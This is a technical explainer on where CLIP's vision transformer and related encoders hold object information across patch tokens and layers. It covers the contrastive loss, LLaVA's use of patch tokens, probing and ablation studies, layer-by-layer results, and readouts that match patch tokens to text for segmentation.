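# How CLIP and other vision transformers represent objects across patch tokens and layers

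## How an image encoder turns a picture into tokens

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and then updates all the tokens together through a stack of layers. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) pairs an image network, called the image encoder, with a second network for text. In the best version of CLIP, the image encoder is a vision transformer. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained the two networks on 400 million images and their accompanying texts, so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. CLIP's image encoder has since become a common part of vision-language models, which are language models that take an image encoder's output as part of their input.

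Suppose we know that an image shows a dog in its lower left corner, and we want to find which tokens, at which layers, carry information about the dog. Neither the encoder's architecture nor CLIP's training guarantees that these are the tokens that lie over the dog, though they may be.

### Patches, positions and layers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, which splits an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, giving $N = HW/P^2$ patches. In CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder at 336 pixels, $P$ is 14 and $N$ is 24 × 24 = 576. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector with 1,024 entries, the initial patch token.

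Attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, treats its input as an unordered set. The encoder therefore adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one slot in the sequence, to each patch token. The slots form a single line, and the embeddings initially contain no information about which slots are neighbours in the picture, so the network has to learn the two-dimensional layout from data. The encoder also puts a class token at the front of the sequence. This token belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image. The 336-pixel encoder works on 577 tokens in total, made up of 576 patch tokens and the class token.

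Each of its 24 layers changes every token twice, both times by addition. Write $z_i^{\ell}$ for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $i = 0$ for the class token, and leave out a normalisation step, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, do in their main derivation:

$$\hat z_i^{\ell} = z_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell}, \qquad z_i^{\ell} = \hat z_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

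The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a small two-layer network, the MLP, which works on one token at a time. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention:

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=0}^{N} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, W^{\ell,h} z_j^{\ell-1}$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention heads, 16 in this model size. Each head computes its own weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which sum to one over all tokens $j$ and depend on how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match under that head's learned comparison. The matrix $W$ turns the state of token $j$ into its contribution to token $i$. No mask restricts the sum, so even in the first layer the bottom-right patch can use information from the top-left patch.

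Each step adds to a token's existing state, so its final state equals its first state plus everything the 24 layers added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The original patch remains a term in the sum, which is a weak reason to expect the token to keep describing its own place in the image. Later terms can be much larger than the first one or cancel it, and a single attention step can bring in information from anywhere in the image. A token's content can therefore change completely even though its index in the sequence stays the same.

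### What CLIP's training acts on

For a batch of $B$ images with their captions, let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length one. Their product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity. Multiply it by a learned temperature factor to get $s_{ij} = e^{t}\, u_i \cdot v_j$. The loss that Radford and colleagues minimise is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right)$$

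The first term is small when image $i$ matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second term is small when caption $i$ matches its own image better than the other images. The training batch size is 32,768, so each step compares about a billion pairings, of which 32,768 are correct.

The source of $u_i$ matters for locating objects. In the vision transformer, $u_i$ is a linear projection of only the class token's final state, $u_i \propto W_{\text{img}}\, z_0^{L}$. (Radford and colleagues also trained convolutional encoders, where a pooling layer condenses the grid of features into one vector, so the caption is still compared with a single vector.) The final states of the 576 patch tokens don't appear in the loss. Earlier patch states affect it only through the class token's attention, either directly or after they have influenced one another. Training therefore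 favors patch tokens that are useful to the class token. The loss would be the same if the encoder moved all the information about the dog into three tokens over the lawn and the class token collected it from there.

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) argues that captions only approximate an image's content, so training on them may not bring out detailed pixel-level information. The paper gives this as a reason for its own method but does not measure it, and some evidence on spatial relations counts against a strong version of the claim.

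Three other ways to train the same architecture serve as comparisons. DINOv2 uses no text and combines two losses. One matches the class tokens that a student and a teacher network compute from different crops of an image, and the other trains the student to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The masked autoencoder (MAE), introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), removes about 75% of the patches and learns to reconstruct their pixels from the rest. An ImageNet-supervised transformer, like those Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained, learns to classify images from their class tokens. DINOv2 is the most informative contrast with CLIP because its second loss acts directly on patch tokens. However, the two also differ in their training images, so a difference in their patch tokens need not come from the loss.

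### From the encoder to a language model

Many vision-language models use the patch tokens that CLIP's loss leaves out. The standard example is LLaVA, which connects CLIP's encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, through a single learned matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), which introduced LLaVA, tested patch tokens from both before and after the encoder's last layer. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP and switched to the 336-pixel encoder.

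In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder produces 576 patch tokens with 1,024 entries each. The adapter, a two-layer MLP, maps each token to the width of the language model's word vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the shapes as 576 × 1,024 before this step and 576 × 5,120 after it. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model together with the vectors of the user's question, and the model generates an answer from the combined sequence. The language model has 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

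The adapter processes each token separately. Visual token 300 depends only on patch token 300, so any location in the picture we can assign to the patch token also applies to the visual token. CLIP's weights stay frozen while LLaVA trains. In the original recipe, the first stage trains only the adapter, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and the second trains the adapter and the language model. Apart from a correct guess based on the question, anything LLaVA gets right about a particular image therefore depends on patch tokens shaped by CLIP's own training.

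### From an object's outline to a list of tokens

Identifying an object's tokens requires a rule that turns its box or mask into token indices. In the same 336-pixel image, an object's box might run from (100, 150) to (170, 220), in pixels from the top left corner. Horizontally, 100/14 = 7.1 and 170/14 = 12.1, so the box touches columns 7 to 12, counting from zero. Vertically, 150/14 = 10.7 and 220/14 = 15.7, so it touches rows 10 to 15. Counting every patch the box touches gives 6 × 6 = 36 object tokens, about 6% of the image's patch tokens.

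If the patches run row by row, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ has index $24r + c$. The first object token has index 247 and the last has index 372. In the encoder's own sequence, the class token is at position 0 and each patch token moves up by one, so it is easy to study the wrong patches by mistake.

The count of 36 object tokens includes every patch that overlaps the box at all. Column 12 is included even though the box covers only two of its fourteen pixels of width. Requiring the box to cover at least half of a patch's area leaves 5 × 5 = 25 tokens, and requiring full coverage leaves 16. The 36 patches together cover 84 × 84 pixels, while the box covers 70 × 70, so roughly 30% of what they show is background, and more if the object does not fill its box. A pixel mask reduces the error from the object not filling its box, but not the error from patches extending past the box.

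Annotations refer to the original photograph, so they need the same preprocessing as the image. If the pipeline crops a 640 × 480 photograph to its central square and shrinks that to 336 × 336 pixels, a point $(x, y)$ moves to $(0.7(x - 80),\ 0.7y)$, and the crop may completely remove objects near the left and right edges.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) also consider the object tokens plus one or two rings of neighbours, because information may spread across the object's boundary. In the worked example, one ring gives 8 × 8 = 64 tokens and two rings give 10 × 10 = 100. A ring adds proportionally more tokens to a small object. The objects that Neo and colleagues selected cover 12.6 tokens on average, and 33.4 with one ring, so the ring contains more tokens than the object. Any result that includes rings therefore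 needs a comparison with an equal number of tokens from elsewhere.

### Reading information and removing it

One way to test whether a set of tokens carries information about an object is to train a probe, a small classifier, on frozen token vectors. A linear probe computes $\text{softmax}(Az + b)$ from a token vector $z$. The experimenter fits $A$ and $b$ on tokens with known labels ("dog", "no dog") and tests the probe on new images. High accuracy means the probe can extract the information from the tokens, but that information may come from context. For example, a probe could make a fair guess at "refrigerator" from a patch of kitchen floor even if no information has moved there from the refrigerator's patches.

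Ablation replaces tokens with an uninformative value and measures what the model can no longer do. Neo and colleagues use the average visual token $\bar e$ over 50,000 ImageNet images, so that for a chosen set $S$ of positions

$$e_i' = \bar e \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad e_i' = e_i \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Replacing the tokens with an average vector keeps the input similar to what the language model normally receives, unlike replacing them with zeros. If LLaVA named the dog before the replacement but not after, the removed tokens mattered for that answer.

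The two tests can disagree, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, on pairs of photographs that differ only in whether one object is left or right of another. A model solved a pair if it matched both photographs to the right captions, so guessing solves 25% of pairs. CLIP solved 1.9% in one set and 10.8% in another, while LLaVA-1.5 solved 93.2% and 97.1%. In the first set, CLIP matched 49% of individual photographs correctly. Combined with the 1.9% of pairs solved, this implies that it gave both photographs the same caption in about 94% of pairs. CLIP's own score therefore barely depends on left and right, although another network can use the encoder's output to tell them apart.

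LLaVA acts as a very large probe here, so the result does not show that any one patch token represents "left of the plate". A language model that finds the mug in one visual token and the plate in another can work out the relation from their order. A second experiment shows more clearly where the information is. Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA that receives only the class token. It solved 8.7% of the left/right pairs in the first set, compared with 68.9% for a version that receives all patch tokens and was trained with the same efficient method.

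Neo and colleagues translated the states of visual tokens inside LLaVA's language model into words. Numbers that might be object counts sometimes appeared at background positions. Ablating those tokens did not change LLaVA's description of the image, and the numbers still appeared afterwards. The researchers suspect that the language model itself produces the numbers as it processes the sequence.

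A probe's result also depends on how much processing the probe can do. Kaiming He and colleagues varied the depth of the decoder that MAE uses only during training. With one decoder block instead of eight, the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe on the encoder dropped from 73.5% to 65.5%, but retraining the whole encoder for the task gave almost the same accuracy (84.8% with one block and 84.9% with eight). The linear score mainly reflected how accessible the information was. Ablation can miss information that two groups of tokens both hold, because removing either group alone may do no harm. An experimenter who removes them one at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither group holds it.

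### Four places where the object could be

Information about an object could lie in the tokens for the object's own patches, spread into neighbouring tokens, gather in a few tokens elsewhere, or exist only in the class token. A probe, or an ablation in a vision-language model, should give different results in each case.

| Where the information is | What a probe should find | What ablation should find |
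|---|---|---|
| At the object's own patches | Object tokens reveal the object; other tokens allow only a guess from context | Removing the object tokens makes the model miss the object; removing as many others does not |
| Spread to neighbours | Accuracy declines gradually with distance from the object | Adding a ring to the removed set does much more damage than adding as many distant tokens |
| In a few tokens elsewhere | Those few tokens reveal the object, wherever they lie | Removing those few does heavy damage; removing the object tokens does little |
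| Only in the class token | No patch token reveals the object | A model that receives only patch tokens cannot name the object in the first place |

The claim in the last row is hard to defend in its strict form, since LLaVA receives only patch tokens and can still name objects. The class token also holds a lot of information. CLIP uses only this token to pick the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories for 76.2% of images, without any training on ImageNet's labels.

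Neo and colleagues frame the remaining dispute as whether information about an object is held in the object's own patches or in a few tokens elsewhere. As evidence for the first view, they cite Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. Joseph applied an ImageNet classifier's output layer to each patch separately. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches were classified as cat and the toilet's as toilet, although the network had been trained to predict labels only from the class token. Joseph presents this as a preliminary result on a few images, and the network was not CLIP. As evidence for the second view, Neo and colleagues cite Darcet and colleagues, who found outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large norms. These tokens often lie in plain background and seem to hold information about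 the whole image.

More than one of these possibilities can be true at once. The encoder may keep a dog's breed and colour at the dog's patches and store the fact that the scene is a park in a few outlier tokens, while the class token holds a compressed copy of both. A token that describes its own patch in layer 6 may also hold different information by layer 22. To say where CLIP represents an object, we therefore need to specify the layer, the kind of information, and whether the evidence comes from reading the tokens or from removing them.

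## How patch tokens change from layer to layer

CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder has 24 layers, and each gives every patch token a new state, so a study of where the encoder represents an object has to pick one layer or compare them all. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) describes using the last layer as standard practice and finds that this often misses the best features. In most recent measurements of encoders trained like CLIP, an earlier layer does better than the last, although the margin for the original CLIP is small.

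### Probing one layer at a time

A layer-by-layer study trains a separate linear probe on the frozen patch tokens of each layer. With 336-pixel images, the 24 layers produce about 14 million numbers per image, or 1.4 terabytes for 50,000 images at two bytes per number. Storing all the tokens is impractical, so it is easier to keep a random sample from each image.

What the resulting curve means depends on the label:

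- **Position:** the token's row or column in the grid. With 24 rows, guessing gives 4.2%.
- **Patch content:** the category that covers most of the patch in a segmentation mask.
- **Object class:** the label of the whole image, assigned to every token in it.

In the picture of the dog, a token over the lawn has the content "grass" and the object class "dog", so a probe that predicts "dog" there may be relying only on context.

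Training and test tokens should come from different images, because tokens from one image resemble each other. The scale of the vectors changes with depth, so each layer needs its own rescaling and regularisation strength.

The basic control is the same architecture with random weights. It matters most for position. The residual stream carries the position embedding forward, so even an untrained encoder may score well. For object class, a useful second control is the same photograph with the object painted out.

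Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, ran a position probe on the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 and on InternViT, another contrastively trained encoder. For each layer, they trained a separate classifier on 50,000 ImageNet images, predicting each axis independently, and tested it on 10,000. Position was readable in the early layers but had largely vanished by the last ones. The tokens may still have held local content, since a token can describe fur without encoding where the fur is. The language model receives the tokens in a fixed order, and position becomes readable again inside it.

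### Earlier results on supervised encoders

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, asked whether a token in the final block still corresponds to its own place in the image. Their transformers had learned to classify a large labelled collection called JFT-300M. For one token position, they took the token's state in $m$ images and formed the $m \times m$ matrix $K$ of inner products between images. The raw pixels at one patch position gave a second matrix $L$. They then compared the two with centred kernel alignment:

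$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC centres both matrices, multiplies them entry by entry, sums the products and scales the sum by a constant. The score is high if images that look alike at that patch also have similar tokens. In the final block, interior tokens were most similar to their own patches, while border tokens also resembled other border patches. A convolutional network showed much weaker localisation.

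The training objective changed the result. Raghu and colleagues trained a second transformer without a class token. It classified images from the average of all final patch tokens, so the loss acted on every token. Its tokens were clearly less tied to their own locations. Raghu and colleagues also trained probes on ten images per ImageNet class. In the averaging model, a probe on a single last-layer token did about as well as one on all the tokens pooled, while probes on the class-token model's patch tokens did poorly. They infer that class-token training leaves patch tokens local and that averaging makes them all global.

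CKA only ranks locations, however. A token can match its own patch better than any other patch and still consist mostly of something else.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, studied when patch tokens come to identify the image's class. They trained no probe. They applied the network's own output matrix, which normally reads only the class token's final state, to every patch token after every block. If the correct class comes in at rank $k$ among $|C|$ classes, counting from zero, the token's score is

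$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

so a score of 1 means that the token puts the correct class first. They used five images per class and compared the scores with those of a randomly initialised network. In the last block, 60.73% of patch tokens put the correct class first in ViT-B/32, 67.04% in ViT-B/16 and 72.58% in ViT-L/16. Average scores rose over the blocks. Tokens over the object identified the class earlier and more strongly than background tokens, but in deep blocks both scored high.

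Vilas and colleagues intervened on ViT-B/32 to find out how background tokens come to encode the object's class. When they cut all attention between different patches, the rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance for 1,000 classes. Cutting attention between the patches and the class token changed nothing. When they removed the object's patches from the input, the rate for background tokens fell only from 56.24% to 38.68%. Finding the object's class in a background token is therefore weak evidence that information moved there from the object.

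These results seem to conflict with the poor results Raghu and colleagues got from probing patch tokens, and an experiment in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) seems to conflict with them even more. The experiment left out the class token until the last block, then applied the classification head to single patch tokens. The head classified 75.75% of images correctly on average across patches. The paper attributes this to the last layer mixing the tokens until they hold roughly the same information.

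Part of the difference probably comes from how each study read classes from the tokens. Vilas and colleagues used each network's own output matrix, which had already been trained on the classes in question, while Raghu and colleagues trained new probes on ten images per ImageNet class. This can matter a lot. The averaging model's tokens did well with trained probes in the 2021 study, but a similar model had the lowest rate (52.09%) of the variants that Vilas and colleagues read through the output matrix.

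In some inner layers, trained probes recovered the class more accurately than the output matrix did, but the probes' scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the network's decision.

### Contrastive encoders peak before the last layer

*Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of how CLIP's patch tokens change across layers. Using 1,000 images from each of four segmentation datasets, they tested how well the cosine similarity of two patch tokens indicates whether the patches show the same category, and how well each token matches the text for its category. In both models tested, the ability to tell categories apart rose through the early layers, then fell over the layers just before the final one (two layers in ViT-B/16 and seven in ViT-L/14). The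 match with text kept improving, but only slightly near the end.

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, found a larger effect in their own encoder. Perception Encoder is a family of image and video encoders from Meta, trained with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, and its largest member has 50 layers. The researchers compared frozen features from different layers of several encoders, including SigLIP 2, which adds captioning and spatial losses to a contrastive loss. They used three spatial tasks. Tracking follows an object through a video by matching tokens, with no additional training. Segmentation uses a linear probe. Depth estimation uses a trained decoder that combines information across patches, and is scored by error, so lower is better.

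| Encoder | Tracking: best / last (best layer) | Segmentation: best / last (best layer) | Depth error: best / last (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 39.4 / 37.1 (17 of 24) | 39.4 / 38.3 (19 of 24) | 0.366 / 0.397 (19 of 24) |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 51.4 / 45.3 (15 of 27) | 44.0 / 42.9 (24 of 27) | 0.306 / 0.329 (25 of 27) |
| SigLIP 2 g | 43.5 / 38.8 (32 of 40) | 42.1 / 41.3 (34 of 40) | 0.302 / 0.324 (34 of 40) |
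| DINOv2-L | 58.7 / 58.2 (23 of 24) | 47.3 / 47.3 (24 of 24) | 0.297 / 0.308 (23 of 24) |
| DINOv2-g | 58.5 / 58.5 (40 of 40) | 48.7 / 48.4 (37 of 40) | 0.279 / 0.290 (27 of 40) |
| Perception Encoder G | 56.8 / 42.8 (32 of 50) | 41.5 / 38.6 (44 of 50) | 0.249 / 0.309 (39 of 50) |

The best layer always scores at least as high as the last, because the last layer is one of the candidates, so differences of half a point mean little. On tracking, Perception Encoder scores 14 points lower at its last layer than at its best, while CLIP scores 2.3 points lower. On segmentation, CLIP's drop is only 1.1 points. The case for using intermediate layers is much stronger for Perception Encoder, the newer model, than for CLIP, the encoder inside LLaVA.

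DINOv3 behaves more like its predecessor, DINOv2. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that classification and segmentation improve smoothly over the layers of its 7-billion-parameter model, while depth, tracking and 3D correspondence peak around layer 32. Because the intermediate layers are only slightly better than the last one, the paper recommends using the last layer by default.

Language models also do better with an earlier layer of Perception Encoder than with its last. Bolya and colleagues connected a 3-billion-parameter language model to layer 41, 47 or 50 (the last) and trained the combination. The average scores were 76.9, 78.1 and 75.9, respectively. Layer 50 fell behind mainly on questions about text, charts and documents, where it scored 56.6 against 65.9 for layer 47. It was the best of the three on captioning and level with layer 47 on general visual questions.

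### Why late layers might drop local detail

Bolya and colleagues propose that the late layers work as a "decoder" that builds the global summary. One reason to expect this is that CLIP's loss doesn't depend on the final patch states. Layer 24 applies the same weights to every token, but training fitted the weights that compute a patch token's update only for their effect on the class token. In the layers just before it, once the summary includes the colour of a collar, the collar's own token no longer has to carry that information.

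Sharing weights between class and patch tokens may work poorly because the tokens are so different. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) measured the similarity between the two types of token inside several pre-trained transformers, including DINOv2. The normalisation step before attention brings this similarity close to zero, and attention then raises it again.

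Perception Encoder instead ends with a pooling block that attends to all the last-layer patch tokens, so the loss reaches their final states, but only through the block's summary of them. In the 50-layer model, attention stays local up to layer 32. From layer 33 onwards, every token attends to a few background tokens, which resemble the outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues described. Tracking performance peaks just before these background tokens appear.

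The training experiments give the proposal some support. Bolya and colleagues changed the training recipe of a 24-layer CLIP model one step at a time and measured how well each layer's frozen features worked for object detection. The best layer improved by almost 10 points in total, while the last layer stopped improving after an early step. A larger batch and a different optimiser, which help the model fit the contrastive loss, did not improve the features for detection. Switching to attention pooling changed how performance varied across layers and moved the best layer deeper.

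The captioning result also fits this explanation, because contrastive training compares images with caption-like text, while reading small print requires local detail. But the pattern also appears in DINOv2, which is trained with a loss on its patch tokens and not just on a pooled summary. When a language model answers questions using features from the largest DINOv2 model, performance peaks at the middle layers and then declines. A broader interpretation is that late layers specialise in whatever reduces the training loss.

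Zhou, Jiang and Zhu attribute part of CLIP's decline to abnormal tokens, which attract attention from nearly all other tokens and make those tokens more alike. When they increased the weight of the residual path in late layers, without any retraining, patch tokens became better at separating categories. This suggests that what the late blocks add causes some of the damage. However, performance on most tasks in Perception Encoder peaks after layer 33, by which point abnormal tokens have appeared, so their appearance alone can't destroy all useful local information.

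### Lost or harder to read

A falling probe curve doesn't show that information has gone. Let $Z^{\ell}$ be all the tokens after layer $\ell$, and let $Y$ be any fact about the image. Since the next layer computes $Z^{\ell+1}$ from $Z^{\ell}$ alone, the mutual information between tokens and fact cannot grow:

$$I(Y; Z^{\ell+1}) \le I(Y; Z^{\ell})$$

A rising curve means that the information has become easier to read or has moved into the tokens under test. A falling curve may mean that the encoder has discarded the information, moved it to other tokens or encoded it in a way that a linear classifier can't use.

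*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes some of these cases by reading the same frozen features in three ways. A linear probe and a small nonlinear network each use one token at a time, and a larger decoder combines tokens from the whole image. If the nonlinear network does much better than the linear probe, the token contains the information, but in a nonlinear form. If only the larger decoder succeeds, the information is probably spread over several tokens.

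On depth estimation, DINOv2 scored 0.916, 0.933 and 0.948 with the three readouts, while MAE scored 0.603, 0.639 and 0.702. A linear probe alone would have understated how much depth information MAE's features contain. But a large decoder can also work out depth from the layout of a room, so its advantage over a linear probe partly reflects its own computation rather than the encoder's.

The same researchers kept only the directions that their linear probe used most. For MAE, 32 directions preserved over 98% of the linear probe's score, while random directions preserved almost none of it. The probe therefore uses few directions, but the others may still contain useful information that the frozen probe wasn't trained to use. Training a new probe on the remaining directions would test this.

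Zhou, Zou and colleagues did not include CLIP, and their three-way comparison combined features from several layers. Testing whether CLIP's later layers lose information or make it harder to read would require running the linear probe, the nonlinear probe and the large decoder on each layer separately, with equal training data. If the gap between the two probes widened towards layer 24, that would suggest the information is still there but harder to read. If the performance of both probes fell together and the large decoder's fell too, the information would more likely have been lost.

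A second test, reconstruction, trains a small network to predict a token's layer-17 state from its layer-24 state, then applies the layer-17 probe to the prediction. If the probe still works, and works better than when the network is given only the class token and the position, the token still contains the local detail at layer 24.

The evidence so far suggests that category information in CLIP's patch tokens becomes harder to read in the late layers, rather than being lost. Raw cosine similarity gets much worse at separating categories over these layers, but a linear segmentation probe, which can learn to ignore unhelpful directions, loses only 1.1 points between layer 19 and the last layer. In Perception Encoder, by contrast, depth error is 24% higher at the last layer than at layer 39 even with the large decoder, so some detail has either been lost or become hard for a strong decoder to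 recover.

### How the choice of layer misleads

In the table above, DINOv2-g beats Perception Encoder on depth at the last layer (0.290 against 0.309), but Perception Encoder wins when each model is read at its best layer (0.249 against 0.279). On tracking, the gap between them shrinks from almost 16 points to less than two. Testing only the last layer would therefore make contrastive training appear to produce poor spatial features, when the poor results come from the choice of layer. Bolya and colleagues suggest that the same mistake may explain earlier findings that contrastive encoders stop improving on such tasks as they grow. In their own models, results from the last layer stopped improving with size, while results from the best layer continued to improve.

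Layer numbers aren't directly comparable between models. Tracking performance peaks at layer 32 in both Perception Encoder G and SigLIP 2 g, but that is 64% of the way through the first and 80% of the way through the second. Odonnat and colleagues therefore index layers by relative depth, which makes curves easier to compare, but two models at the same relative depth may still be at different stages of processing. For example, Bolya and colleagues estimate that the "decoder" takes up 6 of 24 layers (25%) in their smaller model and 18 of 50 (36%) in the larger. The best layer also depends on the task. A tracker that matches raw tokens can't filter out the global ones, so its performance peaks at an earlier layer than performance on a task with a trained decoder.

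Each transformer layer can be read at several points, and the choice affects how well a probe performs. Odonnat and colleagues tested eight points within each block, using nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models, none of them CLIP. They averaged the patch tokens and classified whole images, so their results measure the quality of the features but not where they are in the image. The best combination of layer and point used the block's output, which most studies read, in only 5.9% of cases, and the activations inside the MLP in 64.8%. Reading those activations at the last layer recovered 41.9% of the possible gain on average, compared with 31.9% from choosing the best layer and reading its output. The activations are generally wider vectors, which give a linear probe more dimensions to use, so some of the advantage may come from the probe.

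## Matching patch tokens to words

CLIP's text encoder produces vectors in the same space as its image summary, so we can read patch tokens without training a probe. We project each patch token into the shared space, compare it with the text vectors for "dog" and "grass", and colour the patch by the better match. If we leave CLIP's last layer unchanged, the resulting map is poor. Since 2021, several groups have got much better maps from the same frozen weights, mostly by changing how the last layer runs. The faults that each change fixes are evidence about where the local content was.

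### From similarities to labels

*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The text encoder turns "a photo of a dog" into a vector $w_{\text{dog}}$, and does the same for every other label on a list. Each final patch token goes through the normalisation and the projection $W_{\text{img}}$ that CLIP normally applies to the class token. The score of label $c$ at patch $i$ is then

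$$s_{ic} = \cos\!\left(W_{\text{img}}\,\text{LN}(z_i^{L}),\; w_c\right)$$

The label with the highest score wins the patch, and interpolation enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image.

Take one patch over the dog's flank and suppose that its similarities are 0.24 for "dog", 0.22 for "grass" and 0.19 for "sky". To get probabilities, we multiply by CLIP's temperature factor, which is about 100 after training, and apply a softmax:

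$$p(\text{dog}) = \frac{e^{24}}{e^{24}+e^{22}+e^{19}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}+e^{-5}} \approx 0.88$$

With a factor of 1 instead of 100, the three labels would get 34%, 33% and 32%. Training fitted the factor to whole images and captions, so there is no reason to treat 88% as a calibrated probability for a single patch.

The answer also depends on the list. Suppose that "golden retriever" has a similarity of 0.25 with the same patch.

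| Labels on the list | dog | grass | sky | golden retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, grass, sky | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | not listed |
| grass, sky | not listed | 95% | 5% | not listed |
| dog, grass, sky, golden retriever | 26% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 70% |

The token is identical in all three rows. Without "dog" on the list, the patch is labelled as grass, with more apparent confidence than when it was labelled as a dog. This happens in practice. PASCAL Context, a segmentation dataset, has no category for bears, and *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (Zhou, Loy and Dai, 2021) reports that its method labelled a teddy bear as "bedclothes".

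There are several ways to leave a patch unmatched to any label, all imperfect. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) mentions adding the word "background" to the list. *Sparse Attention* uses a threshold on PASCAL VOC, tries a range of values and reports the best result, which favours the method. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) scores each label separately by comparing "This is a photo of" with "This is a photo without". If our patch scored 0.240 and 0.235 on the two sentences, "dog" would get 62% (again with a factor of 100), regardless of the other labels on the list. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP handles negation badly, but argue that the method needs only a meaningful difference between the two sentences.

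The usual score for a whole map is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, we divide the number of pixels that both the map and the human annotation assign to it by the number that either assigns to it, then average over categories. PASCAL VOC has a version with 20 object categories that ignores all other pixels, and a version that adds background as a 21st category. *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 41.8 on the first version and 16.2 on the second for plain CLIP, and 80.9 and 51.8 for its repaired readout. The 20-category version doesn't penalize a map for labeling an entire lawn "dog", so the 21-category scores are the relevant ones for locating objects.

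The wording of the labels also matters. Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023), in *SCLIP*, report 59.1 on the 21-category version. Lan and colleagues reran the method under their standard setting, without renaming any classes, and got 51.4. When Wang and colleagues tested a similar image size, their score changed by only 0.2 points, so the names probably account for most of the gap.

### Why the plain map fails

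COCO-Stuff labels every pixel with one of 171 categories, including materials such as grass. Plain CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder scores 4.4 there, while networks trained on segmentation masks score around 40.

CLIP often picks the right words for an image but matches them to the wrong patches. Wang and colleagues gave it ten labels for a photograph of a flamingo standing in water. It correctly picked flamingo and water over distractors such as building and person, but labelled the bird as water and its surroundings as flamingo. They plotted the last layer's attention and found that patches in very different places attended to much the same positions.

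This swap between object and background is systematic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, scaled each label's map to run from 0 to 100 and subtracted the average score outside the object from the average score on it. On PASCAL VOC the difference was −19.9 for ViT-B/16 and −24.4 for ViT-L/14, so the background matched the object's name better than the object did. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) had already reported this pattern and proposed reversing the map. In the 2023 comparison, reversal raised the overlap between map and object on PASCAL VOC from 17.4 to 37.4 (mIoU, scoring one label at a time). Since the reversed map helps locate the object, the final tokens must contain local information despite the plain readout's low scores.

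The swap is less surprising given that CLIP's loss doesn't depend on the final patch states, so training doesn't constrain what the patch tokens' queries retrieve in the last attention step. Zhou, Loy and Dai make this argument for CLIP's convolutional encoder, where the only trained query comes from an average over all positions, but it also applies to the vision transformer.

### Repairing the last layer

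For one attention head, let $q_j$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ be the query, key and value that the last layer computes from token $j$. With $P$ for the output matrix and $m_i$ for the MLP's contribution, the final state of patch $i$ is

$$z_i^{L} = z_i^{L-1} + P\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j + m_i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The repairs change the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, drop some of the three terms, or do both.

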